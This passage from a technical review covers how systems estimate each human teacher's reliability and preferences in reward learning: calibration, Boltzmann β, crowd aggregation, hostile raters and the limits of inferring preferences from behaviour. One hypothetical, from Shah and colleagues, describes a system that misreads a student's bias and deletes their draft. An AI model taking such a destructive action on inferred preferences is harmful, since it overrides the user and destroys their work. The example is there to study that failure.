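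*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested the method on 26 volunteers, who watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. The algorithm assumed C = 0.7 for all of them. On two boards, agents that used the volunteers' labels averaged 462 and 413 points over 1,000 games, compared with 444 and 372 for agents that used a simulated expert's labels and 426 and 354 for agents with no labels. The simulated expert knew only one way to win and marked other good moves as wrong, whereas the volunteers accepted several ways.

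The volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time. Agents scored higher when the algorithm counted these silences as approval than when it counted them as criticism, even with labels from people who had just heard that Pac-Man would take silence as criticism. Cederborg and colleagues point out that most moves in the videos were much better than random ones, so approving of everything was already a good policy. The result therefore doesn't show that people generally mean silence as praise.

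The model from Loftin and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose that 95% of the moves in a video are good and the viewer is the reward-focused trainer described earlier. A move she doesn't respond to still has a 76% chance of being good. Her silence is evidence against the move, but not enough to outweigh the high share of good moves. Cederborg and colleagues left it to future work to fit the meaning of silence to each teacher.

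They also used one value of C for everyone. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) estimates C for each trainer while the agent learns. The agent compares the trainer's labels with its current probability that each action is best. If that probability is 90% for an action the trainer has called right three times and wrong once, the estimate of C is (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1)/4 = 0.7. The new estimate changes how much the labels count, which changes the agent's probabilities, so the calculation repeats. The agent then averages the results over the situations it meets.

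Yamagata and colleagues tested this with eight simulated trainers in a small version of Pac-Man. The trainers' true consistencies (C) ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, and each gave feedback 20% of the time. The estimates for all eight converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than one that fixed C at 0.8 for every trainer. In tests with one trainer at a time, a trainer with C = 0.2 was about as useful as one with C = 0.8, because the agent learned to reverse the first trainer's labels. When the agent instead fixed C at 0.8, a trainer whose true C was far from 0.8 severely harmed its learning.

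The agent could recognise a trainer whose feedback was backwards because the game also gave it points, but interactive reinforcement learning often has no such score. The method also assumes that all trainers are judging the same goal, so it would treat a person with unusual tastes as unreliable.

### Teaching by example

The idea of inferring a person's strategy alongside their goal also applies beyond reward and punishment. *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to sort screws into short and long. In each round, the person points to one screw that counts as short. Some people choose the longest short screw to show where the limit is, and others choose a short screw at random.

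Suppose a person points to a 3 cm screw when a 5 cm screw is also on the table. If she is showing the limit, the limit is just above 3 cm, but if she is choosing at random, it could be anywhere above 3 cm. In the next round, she points to the 5 cm screw. Someone showing the limit would be unlikely to make both choices, so the robot should now infer that she chooses at random and that the limit is at least 5 cm.

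To reach this conclusion, the robot keeps a probability for every pair of limit and strategy. After each choice, it multiplies each pair's probability by the chance that a person with that limit and strategy would have made the choice, then rescales the results. In simulations with 100,000 users, this robot sorted more screws correctly than robots that assumed the same strategy for everyone. In one test, 90% of the users showed the limit, but the robot started with equal probabilities for the two strategies. After several rounds, it still performed nearly as well as a robot that was given each user's strategy.

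Losey and O'Malley found a similar advantage using only simulated users, who demonstrated routes across a grid and exaggerated either its good or its bad squares. These users never changed strategy, though, and the robot knew the possible strategies in advance. When the researchers added noise that the robot's model did not cover, the robot became worse at identifying the strategy but still chose routes about as well as a robot that knew the strategy.

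### Scores, voices and personality

The studies so far let people say only yes, no or nothing, or point to an example. Numerical scores leave more room for personal style. *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. Players must find three cards that are either all alike or all different on each of four features (number, shape, colour and fill). A wrong attempt can come close by including some of the three correct cards or by satisfying the rule on some of the four features.

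Everyone saw the same attempts and wanted the robot to find the same cards, but they gave partial credit for different things. The scores nine people gave depended significantly only on the number of correct cards, seven people's only on the number of respects in which the cards satisfied the rule, and 20 people's on both.

The differences had large effects on learning. For each person, Georgiou and colleagues fitted a scoring formula, used it to score ten million simulated attempts, and trained a separate neural network on the scored attempts. The 36 networks solved between 3% and 100% of new boards, averaging 63%. Participants who knew more about machine learning, AI or the game did not have significantly better formulas, although with 36 people the study could have missed a moderate difference. A learner that inferred each person's formula might avoid the worst failures, because it could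 interpret a 6 according to how that person scores. The researchers did not test such a learner.

Trainers who speak to an agent also differ in their tone. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) recorded 14 people who trained an agent by saying "yes" and "no". Five gave significantly more positive than negative feedback. Nearly all said "no" more loudly than "yes", but only seven changed their pitch significantly. One person's voice followed the opposite pattern from the others', and their praise was most expressive for poor actions. An agent that interpreted everyone's tone by the same rule would misjudge this person.

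If such habits followed from traits that a questionnaire can measure, a system could make a first guess about a new trainer before receiving any feedback. Lindner and El-Assady called this an open research question. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence on it in *CHARM*. They recruited 46 people in the atrium of a university building and asked them 28 questions about their personality, education, teaching style, teaching experience, and experience with and trust in robots. The participants then watched a simulated robot assemble a nut and prepare coffee, and rated it on a five-point scale after every 30 actions.

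How quickly people responded had little to do with their questionnaire answers. Their ratings were more closely related to those answers, but the strongest links were with education and experience with robots, not with personality. Fang and colleagues had suggested that conscientious people might respond faster, but the weak results for response time give this idea little support. Links with personality may also have been hard to detect because the questionnaire used only ten questions to measure five traits.

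A neural network predicted people's ratings significantly better when it had their questionnaire answers as well as a computed reward for the robot's actions. The traits themselves may not explain the ratings, because answers to 28 questions are enough to tell 46 people apart, and the network could use them to identify individuals whose ratings it had already seen. To make a first guess about a new trainer, the network would have to predict the ratings of people who were not in its training data.

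## How can a system measure how reliable one person's feedback is?

A questionnaire gives at best a rough first guess about a new trainer. A system can learn more from the person's feedback on a task where the system already knows the right answers, a procedure known as calibration. For example, the designer tells the person that a robot gains a point on every blue square and loses one on every red square, and asks which of two paths scores higher. The right answer doesn't depend on the person's own tastes, so the reward in the Boltzmann formula is known and β is the only unknown. The system can then choose the β that makes the person's answers most probable.

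### What twenty answers can show

Suppose a person compares 20 pairs in which the better option always has a reward 1 higher, and she picks the better one 16 times. The probability of these answers is σ(β)¹⁶ × (1−σ(β))⁴. It is highest when σ(β) equals 80%, the share she got right, so the estimate is β = ln(16/4) ≈ 1.39.

Luck affects this number a great deal. With 14 right answers the estimate would have been 0.85, and with 18 it would have been 2.20. For n answers at a reward difference of d, from someone who is right with probability p, the standard error is

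1/√(n·d²·p(1−p)),

which here is 1/√(20 × 0.16) = 0.56. A 95% range for her β therefore runs from about 0.3 to 2.5. One answer should make an undecided system 57% sure which option is better at the bottom of that range and 92% sure at the top. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers, or 80.

Choosing better pairs improves the estimate of β only a little. Whatever her β is, she will answer almost at random when a pair is nearly tied and almost always correctly when it is very unequal, so neither kind of pair is informative. The most informative pairs are those she would get right about 92% of the time, which for her means a difference of about 1.7. Twenty such pairs would still leave a standard error of 0.47. Very reliable people may also make no mistakes, in which case the best-fitting β is infinite. Someone with β = 3 has a 38% chance of getting all 20 of the original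 pairs right.

A standard remedy is to pull each person's estimate towards the average for everyone. The personal estimate gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of the true values across people and V is the estimate's squared standard error, and the average gets the remaining weight. If people's β averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate of 1.39 gets a weight of 44% and shrinks to 1.17. After 80 answers with the same share correct, its weight would be 76% and it would shrink only to 1.29.

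*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied shrinkage to PRISM, a data set in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. It fitted two numbers to each of 1,394 raters: how many points the rater gives per unit of reward, and how generous the rater is overall. Compared with using one pair of numbers for everybody, personal fits reduced the error in predicting new scores by 7.0% without shrinkage and 8.6% with it. Most of the gain came from accounting for how generous each rater was. Generosity is different from reliability, and correcting for it did not change which answer the model predicted a rater would prefer.

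### Fitted β against a default

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether calibration improves what a system learns afterwards. They used a grid of coloured squares in which the reward depended on the colours the agent crossed. A simulated person first gave feedback 20 times, five for each of four known reward functions, and the system fitted β to this feedback. The system then received five more pieces of feedback about an unknown reward function and used what it had learned to plan a route. The feedback consisted of demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops, in which the person watches a planned path and says where to halt it.

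The score was regret, which is 0 if the agent does as well as it would with the true reward function and 1 if it does no better than acting at random. When the simulated people were noisy, a fitted β gave much lower regret than the usual default of 1 and nearly matched the true β. Fitting β also helped with some simulated people whose errors were systematic. For those who were short-sighted and also gave too much weight to the best moment of a path, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of their biases.

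The fitted values were off by about 0.05 to 0.06 on average, far less than the 0.56 above. This is probably partly because rewards add up along a path, so two paths can differ in total reward by much more than 1. If the difference in the earlier example were 10 instead of 1, the same 16 right answers would give a β of 0.139 with a standard error of 0.056.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the agent move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had no time limit and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

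The system fitted β to a person's feedback on four of the reward functions and used that value when learning the fifth. Compared with β = 1, this reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and, most clearly, when the system selected the type of feedback (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference (p = 0.34) for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The tests seem to treat all 35 trials as independent although each person supplied five, so the p-values are probably too small.

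The study is good evidence that β = 1 is a poor assumption, but weaker evidence for fitting β to each person. It did not compare the personal values with a single β fitted to all seven people. Everyone used the same awkward controls, so a shared model could also have learned to give demonstrations less weight.

### Why overestimating β does more harm

In the simulations, overestimating β raised regret much more than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues explain this with three short proofs.

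If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is among those that best fit their answers, whatever positive β the system assumes. Setting β too low for such a person leaves the system less certain than it could be, but doesn't point it towards a wrong reward function. A higher β concentrates the system's belief on the few reward functions that agree with every answer. If one of those answers was a mistake, the true reward function is not among them. If the option the person chose by mistake has a true reward g lower than the best option's, the system gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β·g) under the true reward function. For g = 1, that limit is 61% with an assumed β of 0.5, 5% with 3, and 0.7% with 5.

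Suppose a system assigns a 90% probability to A being better than B by 1, and a 10% probability to B being better than A by 1. A is better, but the person has a β of 0.5 and picks B by mistake, as she would 38% of the time. If the system assumes the correct β, its probability for A falls to 85%. If it assumes a β of 3, the probability falls to 31% and the system switches to B.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't estimate β well to err on the low side. The argument that underestimation is harmless depends on the system initially favoring no reward over another. A personal model usually starts from what most people like, so underestimating β would make it slower to learn unusual tastes. Suppose the same system starts with a 90% probability that the user prefers A, but she has a β of 3 and prefers B. If the system assumes a β of 3, it will favor B after she chooses it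 once. If it assumes 0.5, she has to choose B five times in a row.

Underestimating a person's reliability also distorts the size of the learned rewards, even when the resulting behaviour is good. In the simulations, a default that was too low barely changed regret but increased the error in the reward values. This error matters if the system later has to weigh one thing the person wants against another.

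### Demonstration or comparison?

β also determines which kind of feedback is worth requesting. A demonstration lets the person choose among many options and can reveal a lot at once, but a noisy person may choose an option that reveals nothing. A comparison offers only two options, and the system can make sure that both are informative.

In a simple example, a robot has to learn which of four corners a person wants it to go to. In a demonstration, the person steers it along one of 16 paths. Four of these paths each lead to a different corner, and the other 12 don't lead to a corner. The path to the wanted corner has a reward of 1 and every other path has a reward of 0. In a comparison, the robot shows paths to two of the corners and the person picks one. The robot then goes to the corner at the end of the path the person steered or picked. If that path doesn't lead to a corner, the robot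 guesses. Without feedback, it would be right 25% of the time.

| The person's β | Right corner after a demonstration | Right corner after a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% | 31% |
| 1 | 32% | 37% |
| 1.79 | 43% | 43% |
| 3 | 66% | 48% |

The robot should ask for a comparison when β is below 1.79 (the logarithm of 6) and for a demonstration when it is above. The person with 16 right answers out of 20 has an estimated β of 1.39, which favours a comparison, but her range of 0.3 to 2.5 extends past 1.79, so twenty calibration answers are not enough to determine which the robot should ask her for.

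Ghosal and colleagues found the same pattern on their grid, where comparisons were more informative at low values of β and demonstrations at high ones. Some earlier systems always begin with demonstrations and then refine the result with comparisons. The finding suggests that this fixed order suits some people better than others.

The table assumes the same β for both kinds of feedback, but the two can differ widely. In one simulation, Ghosal and colleagues set β to 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons. A system that assumed 1 for all three often asked for the wrong kind of feedback, and using the correct β to choose questions mattered more than using it to interpret answers. So a low guess is not always safe, because a system that underestimates how reliable someone's comparisons are may fail to ask for them. The researchers did not account for the time or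 effort each kind of feedback takes, which would also affect the choice.

### Correcting a person's steering

β describes how often a person errs but not in which direction. Someone who always steers half a second late makes errors that a system could predict and undo. Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022), in *MIND MELD*, used calibration for this purpose.

The participants taught a simulated car to reach an orange ball without hitting obstacles. As the car drove, the person turned a steering wheel to show what it should have done at each moment. For calibration, everyone corrected the same 16 recorded drives, the first four for practice. A path planner and an automatic controller supplied the correct steering for every moment of these drives.

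A neural network trained on data from 76 people predicts how far a person's steering is from the correct value. Its inputs are the person's steering before and after a given moment and a short list of numbers that represents their style. Training adjusts the network and everyone's style numbers at the same time. Another part of the network has to recover the style numbers from the steering and the predicted error, which forces the numbers to carry information about the person. For a new person, the system keeps the network fixed and fits only the style numbers to that person's calibration drives. It then corrects the person's steering before the car learns from it.

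On the calibration drives, the correction improved steering signals by 55% for people in the training group and by 37.6% for 42 new people. The new people then used three methods to teach the car a similar drive. With corrected signals, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with DAgger, which learns from the same kind of feedback without correcting it, and 2.6 times as often as when it imitated the person's own driving. The style numbers were moderately correlated (magnitude about 0.5) with how much people over- or under-steered and with how late they reacted. The advantage over DAgger was greater for people who reacted later.

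These are some of the strongest results for calibration with real people. But neither of the other two methods corrected the steering, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain would have come from applying the same average correction to everyone. If most people steer late, for example, shifting everyone's signals by the same amount would help. The method also treats every departure from the planner's route as an error, so it would correct the steering of a person who deliberately kept the car well clear of obstacles.

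A system can use the same information to train the person instead. In *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), the robot estimated how a person's driving fell short, without needing the correct steering, and told the person. People's demonstrations improved on two kinds of error, and the robot learned new tasks better as a result, though the evidence for the robot's improvement is weaker (p = 0.045).

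### Comparing people on the same question

Calibration needs a task with a known reward. A system that only has to rank people by reliability needs less. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, compare people by their answers to the same pair of options. If a person picks the better option with frequency F, then

ln(F/(1−F)) = β × (difference in reward).

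The difference in reward is unknown but the same for everyone, so it cancels when the system compares two people. Someone who is right 80% of the time scores 1.39 and someone who is right 60% of the time scores 0.41, so the first person's β is 3.4 times the second's.

In 100 simulations with one nearly random teacher (β = 0.01) and one better teacher (β = 1), the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell these two teachers apart, but not people with similar β values. The formula also requires each person to judge the same pair many times, and real people remember their earlier answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing at least 20 other items between repeats, and estimates that it takes 15 to 20 repeated items to measure one person's consistency reliably.

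Once the system has a β for each teacher, it can choose whom to ask, though the most reliable teacher is not always the best choice. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, point out that a teacher who never errs shows which option is better but not by how much. A teacher with β = 10 picks the better option more than 99% of the time whether the difference is 0.5 or 2. A teacher with β = 1 picks it 62% of the time when the difference is 0.5 and 88% when it is 2, so her error rate indicates the size of the difference. A system that serves one very reliable user can get the same information by showing her nearly tied pairs, because the error rate depends only on β times the difference.

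Freedman and colleagues built a planner that decides at each step whether to act on the information it has or query a teacher, and which teacher to query. In simulations of recommending research papers, it earned more reward than a version that queried a randomly chosen teacher each time. The random version usually failed to find the best source of papers.

Like the estimates of C in policy shaping, this approach assumes that all teachers want the same thing. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of β could lead a system to consult some groups of people too rarely. Other methods, such as the one in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), estimate reliability from ordinary ratings with no known answers, but they also assume that each comparison has one true answer.

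### Does reliability carry over to other tasks?

Calibration is useful only if people are about as reliable on the real task as on the calibration task. The experiments above test this on tasks similar to the calibration task. Ghosal and colleagues' participants moved from four reward functions to a fifth on the same kind of grid, and Schrum and colleagues chose a test drive that resembled the calibration drives. Both studies also assume that a person's habits stay the same over time.

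Even on one kind of grid, a β fitted to a person under one reward function may not fit them under another. Ghosal and colleagues calculated the best-fitting β for simulated people under many reward functions. It hardly changed for short-sighted people. It varied more for people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and fitting β brought little benefit for them.

Ghafouri and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from real raters. They analysed PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful chatbot prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart.

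The researchers then asked whether inconsistency depends more on the person or the topic. For each person and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they divided the spread of the person's ratings within the theme by the spread of a random selection of that person's ratings. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation in this ratio (a variance of 0.036), and differences between people for only about a ninth (0.008). The rest was unexplained. Age, education, politics and personality predicted almost nothing. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not a stable, predictable trait.

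The conclusion is plausible, but the measure exaggerates it. Dividing by each person's overall spread removes much of the difference between generally erratic and generally steady raters, which is the difference a personal β would capture. A theme can also have a high ratio because its prompts range from mild to severe, which would spread out even a perfectly consistent person's ratings. A fairer test would give the same people repeated items on several topics and check whether those who are steady on one topic are also steady on the others.

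In the same data, the more consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Giving more weight to consistent raters would therefore also change the system's standard for what counts as harmful.

If reliability depends on the topic, a system can give each person a separate β for each topic. Liu, Shi and Sun propose this model in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) and use it to choose both the question and the person to ask. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes β depend on the particular answers being compared, not just on the topic or the person.

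Measuring a person's reliability separately on each topic takes much more data. At 20 calibration answers per topic, a person would need to give 440 answers to cover 22 topics, and each β would still have a standard error of around 0.5. Liu and colleagues' model can represent individual reliability, but when they applied it to PRISM, with 42,306 comparisons and 22 topics, they sorted the raters into 14 groups and estimated a β for each group on each topic. They also set every group's β on one topic to 1, which assumes that all groups are equally reliable on that topic.

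## Can a person's errors be told apart from the person's preferences?

Calibration works because it uses questions whose right answers are already known. In ordinary use, the system has to estimate both the person's reward function and their β from the same choices. This is difficult because choice probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model depend only on the product β × (difference in reward). Someone with β = 1 who values A over B by 2 picks A 88% of the time, and so does someone with β = 2 who values A over B by 1. Repeating the question makes the estimate of that 88% more precise but can't distinguish the two people.

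Asking about other pairs doesn't help either. Suppose the product is 2 for A against B and 1 for B against C. The first gap is then twice as large as the second, but doubling every reward and halving β would give exactly the same predictions. The sign is also uncertain. Someone with β = −1 who values B over A by 2 also picks A 88% of the time, because a person with a negative β usually chooses the option they value less. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. Here the product is identifiable, but β and the reward difference are not identifiable separately.

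### When the ambiguity matters

A system that serves one person can often ignore the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive β does not change the order of that person's options or which plan has the highest expected total. The product of β and the rewards is also enough to predict the person's later choices.

The reward scale matters when the system weighs one person's preferences against another's. Suppose Ann and Ben share a heating system. Ann picks the warm setting over the cool one 88% of the time, and Ben picks the cool one 73% of the time, so β times the reward difference is 2 for Ann and 1 for Ben. If both have β = 1, the warm setting gives the higher total reward, by 1. But if Ann's β is 4 and Ben's is 0.5, Ann prefers warm by only 0.5 and Ben prefers cool by 2. With the same answers, the cool setting now gives the higher total, by 1.5.

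The value of β itself also matters when the system combines a person's answers with a first estimate of what most people like, or chooses what to ask next, as the earlier examples showed.

### Assuming that everyone wants the same thing

The usual solution is to assume that all raters share one reward function and differ only in reliability (β). The system can then work out the ratio between two raters' βs from their answers to the same question, as in Freedman and colleagues' method. The overall scale and sign remain undetermined, but the system has to settle them only once for the whole group.

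Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced an early method of this kind, Crowd-BT. It gives each worker a probability q of answering according to the shared rewards, and a probability 1−q of answering as if every reward had the opposite sign:

P(A over B) = q·σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1−q)·σ(r(B) − r(A)).

At q = 0.5, the answers are random. The parameter q describes a different kind of unreliability from β. A worker with q = 0.9 is right 80% of the time when the difference in reward is 2, and never more than 90% of the time, however large the difference. A worker with β = 0.71 is also right 80% of the time at a difference of 2, but almost always right at 10. Crowd-BT therefore suits people who sometimes click carelessly, while β suits people who struggle with close calls. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*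 (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) took the second approach, fitting a separate noise level for each user and allowing for some hostile users.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the Boltzmann version with an algorithm called BoRaEM. It starts with a reward of 0 for every item and β = 0.8 for every worker, then repeats these steps:

1. For each answer, it takes d, the current reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one, and multiplies it by the worker's β to get η. It then calculates a weight κ = tanh(η/2)/(2η), which is 0.25 when η is 0 and shrinks as η moves away from 0. These weights replace the logistic curve with a quadratic one that is easier to maximise.
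2. Holding the rewards fixed, it sets each worker's β to Σd / (2(Σκd² + 1)), where the sums run over that worker's answers.
3. Holding every β fixed, it finds the best rewards by solving a set of linear equations. It alternates between steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. It shifts the rewards so that they average 0, divides them by their root mean square, and multiplies every β by the same number.

Suppose a worker has compared four pairs whose current rewards differ by 1, and picked the higher-scoring item three times. Then Σd = 3 − 1 = 2, each κ is about 0.24, and the worker's β moves from 0.8 to 0.51. A worker who had picked the lower-scoring item three times would get −0.51, and the algorithm would start counting their answers in reverse. The "+ 1" in the formula pulls β towards 0, so the algorithm treats someone with few answers as nearly random. That is sensible in a crowd that may contain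 spammers, but for a new user, the average person's β would usually be a better starting guess.

Step 4 sets the scale by convention. If two items have rewards of 4 and 0 and a worker has β = 0.5, the rewards become 1 and −1 and β becomes 1. The difference in rewards times β is 2 both before and after. This is harmless when everyone shares the same rewards, but rescaling each person's own reward function this way would treat everyone's preferences as equally strong, so someone who was nearly indifferent to everything would look unreliable.

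The sign comes from the starting value of 0.8, which amounts to assuming that most workers are honest. If every worker started at −0.8, the algorithm would reach the same rewards with their signs reversed, and these would fit the answers equally well.

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on 250,249 judgements about which of two faces was older. It put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.17% for Crowd-BT and 79.01% for a plain Bradley–Terry model that ignored who had answered. The gain was tiny, perhaps because the data set's creators had already removed workers who failed on obvious pairs. On a smaller data set about the difficulty of reading passages, Crowd-BT did best with 70.0%, ahead of BoRaEM's 69.6% and the plain model's 68.0%. When the researchers added simulated spammers, who made up as many as 44% of all workers, BoRaEM held up much better than the plain model.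 But in simulations with no hostile workers and little data, the plain model did better because it had fewer parameters to estimate.

Faces have true ages, so these tests suit the assumption that everyone shares one reward. They show that a system can find bad workers when everyone answers the same factual question.

### Trusting, ignoring or reversing an expert

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to train agents. Its method learns a reward model for behaviour together with a trust value for each expert, which plays the part of β. An expert's trust value rises if their answers agree with the current reward model, drifts towards 0 if their answers are unrelated to it, and falls below 0 if they regularly disagree with it. When the value is negative, the method reverses the expert's answers. It also rescales the trust values so that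 the largest magnitude is 1.

The method determines the sign of the reward by starting with a reward of 0 for all behaviour and equal trust in every expert. The first updates therefore act as an equally weighted vote, and later updates reinforce its result. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one hostile expert, who tended to choose the worse option, the method found the right sign every time. With one reliable expert and three hostile ones, it never did. A version that started from large random rewards found the right sign in only 36% of runs with three reliable experts and one hostile one.

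When one of four experts was hostile, agents trained this way succeeded at a simulated sweeping task about 85% of the time, while agents trained with equal weight on every expert hardly learned it. A consistently hostile expert can be more useful than a random one. In one test with two reliable and two random experts, a walking agent scored 533 after 500 comparisons when a fifth expert was hostile and 263 when the fifth was also random. But an expert who only sometimes reversed answers got a trust near or slightly above 0, so their answers had little effect on training.

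All of these experts were simulated, and most were clearly reliable, random or hostile. Real raters may not fall into such distinct groups. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied continuously across the people in their data, with no separate cluster of bad annotators.

### When unusual taste looks like error

The assumption of a shared reward fails when someone wants something different. Suppose ten people compare chatbot answers. In a third of the pairs, one answer is more accurate, and everyone prefers it. In the rest, one answer is shorter, and nine people prefer it while the tenth prefers the longer one. Each person picks the answer they prefer 90% of the time.

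A shared model will learn to favor accurate answers and short answers. The tenth person's choices match the model's on 90% of the accuracy pairs but only 10% of the length pairs, or 37% overall. Her fitted β is about −0.25, compared with 1 for the others, so the system will treat her vote for an accurate answer as weak evidence against accuracy. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, her choices would match the model's half the time, and the system would ignore her votes.

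She is as reliable as anyone else. A reward function fitted to her alone could predict 90% of her answers, but no reward function can predict a random clicker's answers more than half the time. With enough answers from each person, a personal reward function can therefore separate unusual taste from random error. It can't show whether someone whose answers look noisy is unreliable or just has weak preferences, because either one makes the product of reliability and preference strength small.

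Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that reversing a dissenter's answers is appropriate only if everyone shares an objective, and that it could otherwise override valid minority views. *NUTMEG* (2025) makes a similar criticism of models that estimate annotators' competence by treating consensus as correct. Its model gives each subgroup of annotators a separate true answer for each item, but still allows for individual mistakes. This protects a minority whose members the developer can identify. A person whose tastes differ from those of their own subgroup would still look incompetent, and the studies of demographic groups described earlier suggest that there are many such people.

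How much this distinction matters depends on the task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) arranges labelling tasks by how subjective they are. Disagreement between labellers is mostly noise from inattention or unclear instructions when a task has a right answer, but it carries information that developers should keep when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

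*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) offers some evidence that disagreement over whether a post is hateful or merely offensive does not come from careless reading. Annotators labeled posts and highlighted the words behind their decisions. If careless reading were the cause, people who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. Their highlights overlapped about as much (0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1) as those of people who chose the same label (0.57). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

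This suggests that annotators read the posts similarly but set different thresholds for applying the label. It doesn't show that each person's threshold was stable. Someone who noticed the same words a week later might have chosen the other label, and only repeating the questions could reveal that.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

A personal reward function explains whatever a person does consistently, including their consistent mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has probably underestimated the work, as people tend to. A system that attributed the behaviour to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft to give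 them more writing to do.

The Boltzmann model handles such mistakes badly because it treats each error as independent of the last. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who has taken a slow route to work four days in a row. Given that the person only wants to get there quickly, the Boltzmann model still predicts the fast route on day five. Their model applies the exponential rule to whole policies instead of single trips, so it uses each trip as evidence about the person's habits and predicts the slow route. In the cooking game Overcooked, it adapted to real players in under three minutes and predicted their actions far better than the Boltzmann model did. However, it was given the reward, and without that it could not rule out that the person prefers the slow route.

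Adjusting β is a cruder response. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, it helped with short-sighted people but not with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The more optimistic the person was, the worse the agent did.

Ghosal and colleagues looked for the reason by comparing the biased behaviour with what Boltzmann-rational people would do under many different reward functions. Mildly short-sighted behaviour closely resembled the Boltzmann-rational behaviour for some reward functions. Strongly optimistic behaviour was far from all of them, by about the same amount, so the system had no basis for choosing a reward function. Extremely short-sighted behaviour was about equally close to all of them, so the model fitted well but still couldn't identify the true reward. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee that a personal model has learned what the person wants.

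A person's bias can also help a system infer their preferences, if the system accounts for the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational person walks away from a hole whatever their preferences are, so the system can't infer those preferences from their path. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows where that reward is.

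### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system can't learn both a person's biases and their reward function from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. For every reward function, some planner produces exactly the person's behaviour.

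A user who always picks the shorter answer may want short answers and choose well, want long answers and choose wrongly every time, or have no preference about length and pick short answers out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, so in their setting more data of the same kind can't help.

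Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help the system here. The perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses the sign of the reward and of the planner. The habit explanation is among the simplest, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation has to include the details of the person's biases, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but don't prove it.

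They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Boltzmann rationality with a positive β is one such assumption. Other assumptions can be quite modest. For example, Shejole and colleagues describe an earlier method, FactorBT, that estimates how much irrelevant features, such as which side of the screen an item appears on, sway each worker. It relies on the designer's judgement that nobody really prefers an item for being on the left.

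Length is a harder case. A user who favours long answers may value the detail or may be mistaking length for quality, and the user's choices can't show which. The method will discount the preference if the designer lists length as irrelevant, and will otherwise treat it as taste.

Shah and colleagues tested two assumptions that might be enough to separate errors from preferences. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around grids, half of which also made random errors, and trained a neural network to imitate how each kind planned. One version was trained on 7,000 examples of behaviour with known rewards, then used to infer the unknown rewards behind 1,000 more. The other had no known rewards. It began by assuming that people plan perfectly, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table averages the paper's detailed results for the reward an agent earned by acting on the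 inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum.

| How the system models the person | People without random errors | People with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with some known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learned, starting from perfect planning | 87% | 86% |
| Assumed to be perfect | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
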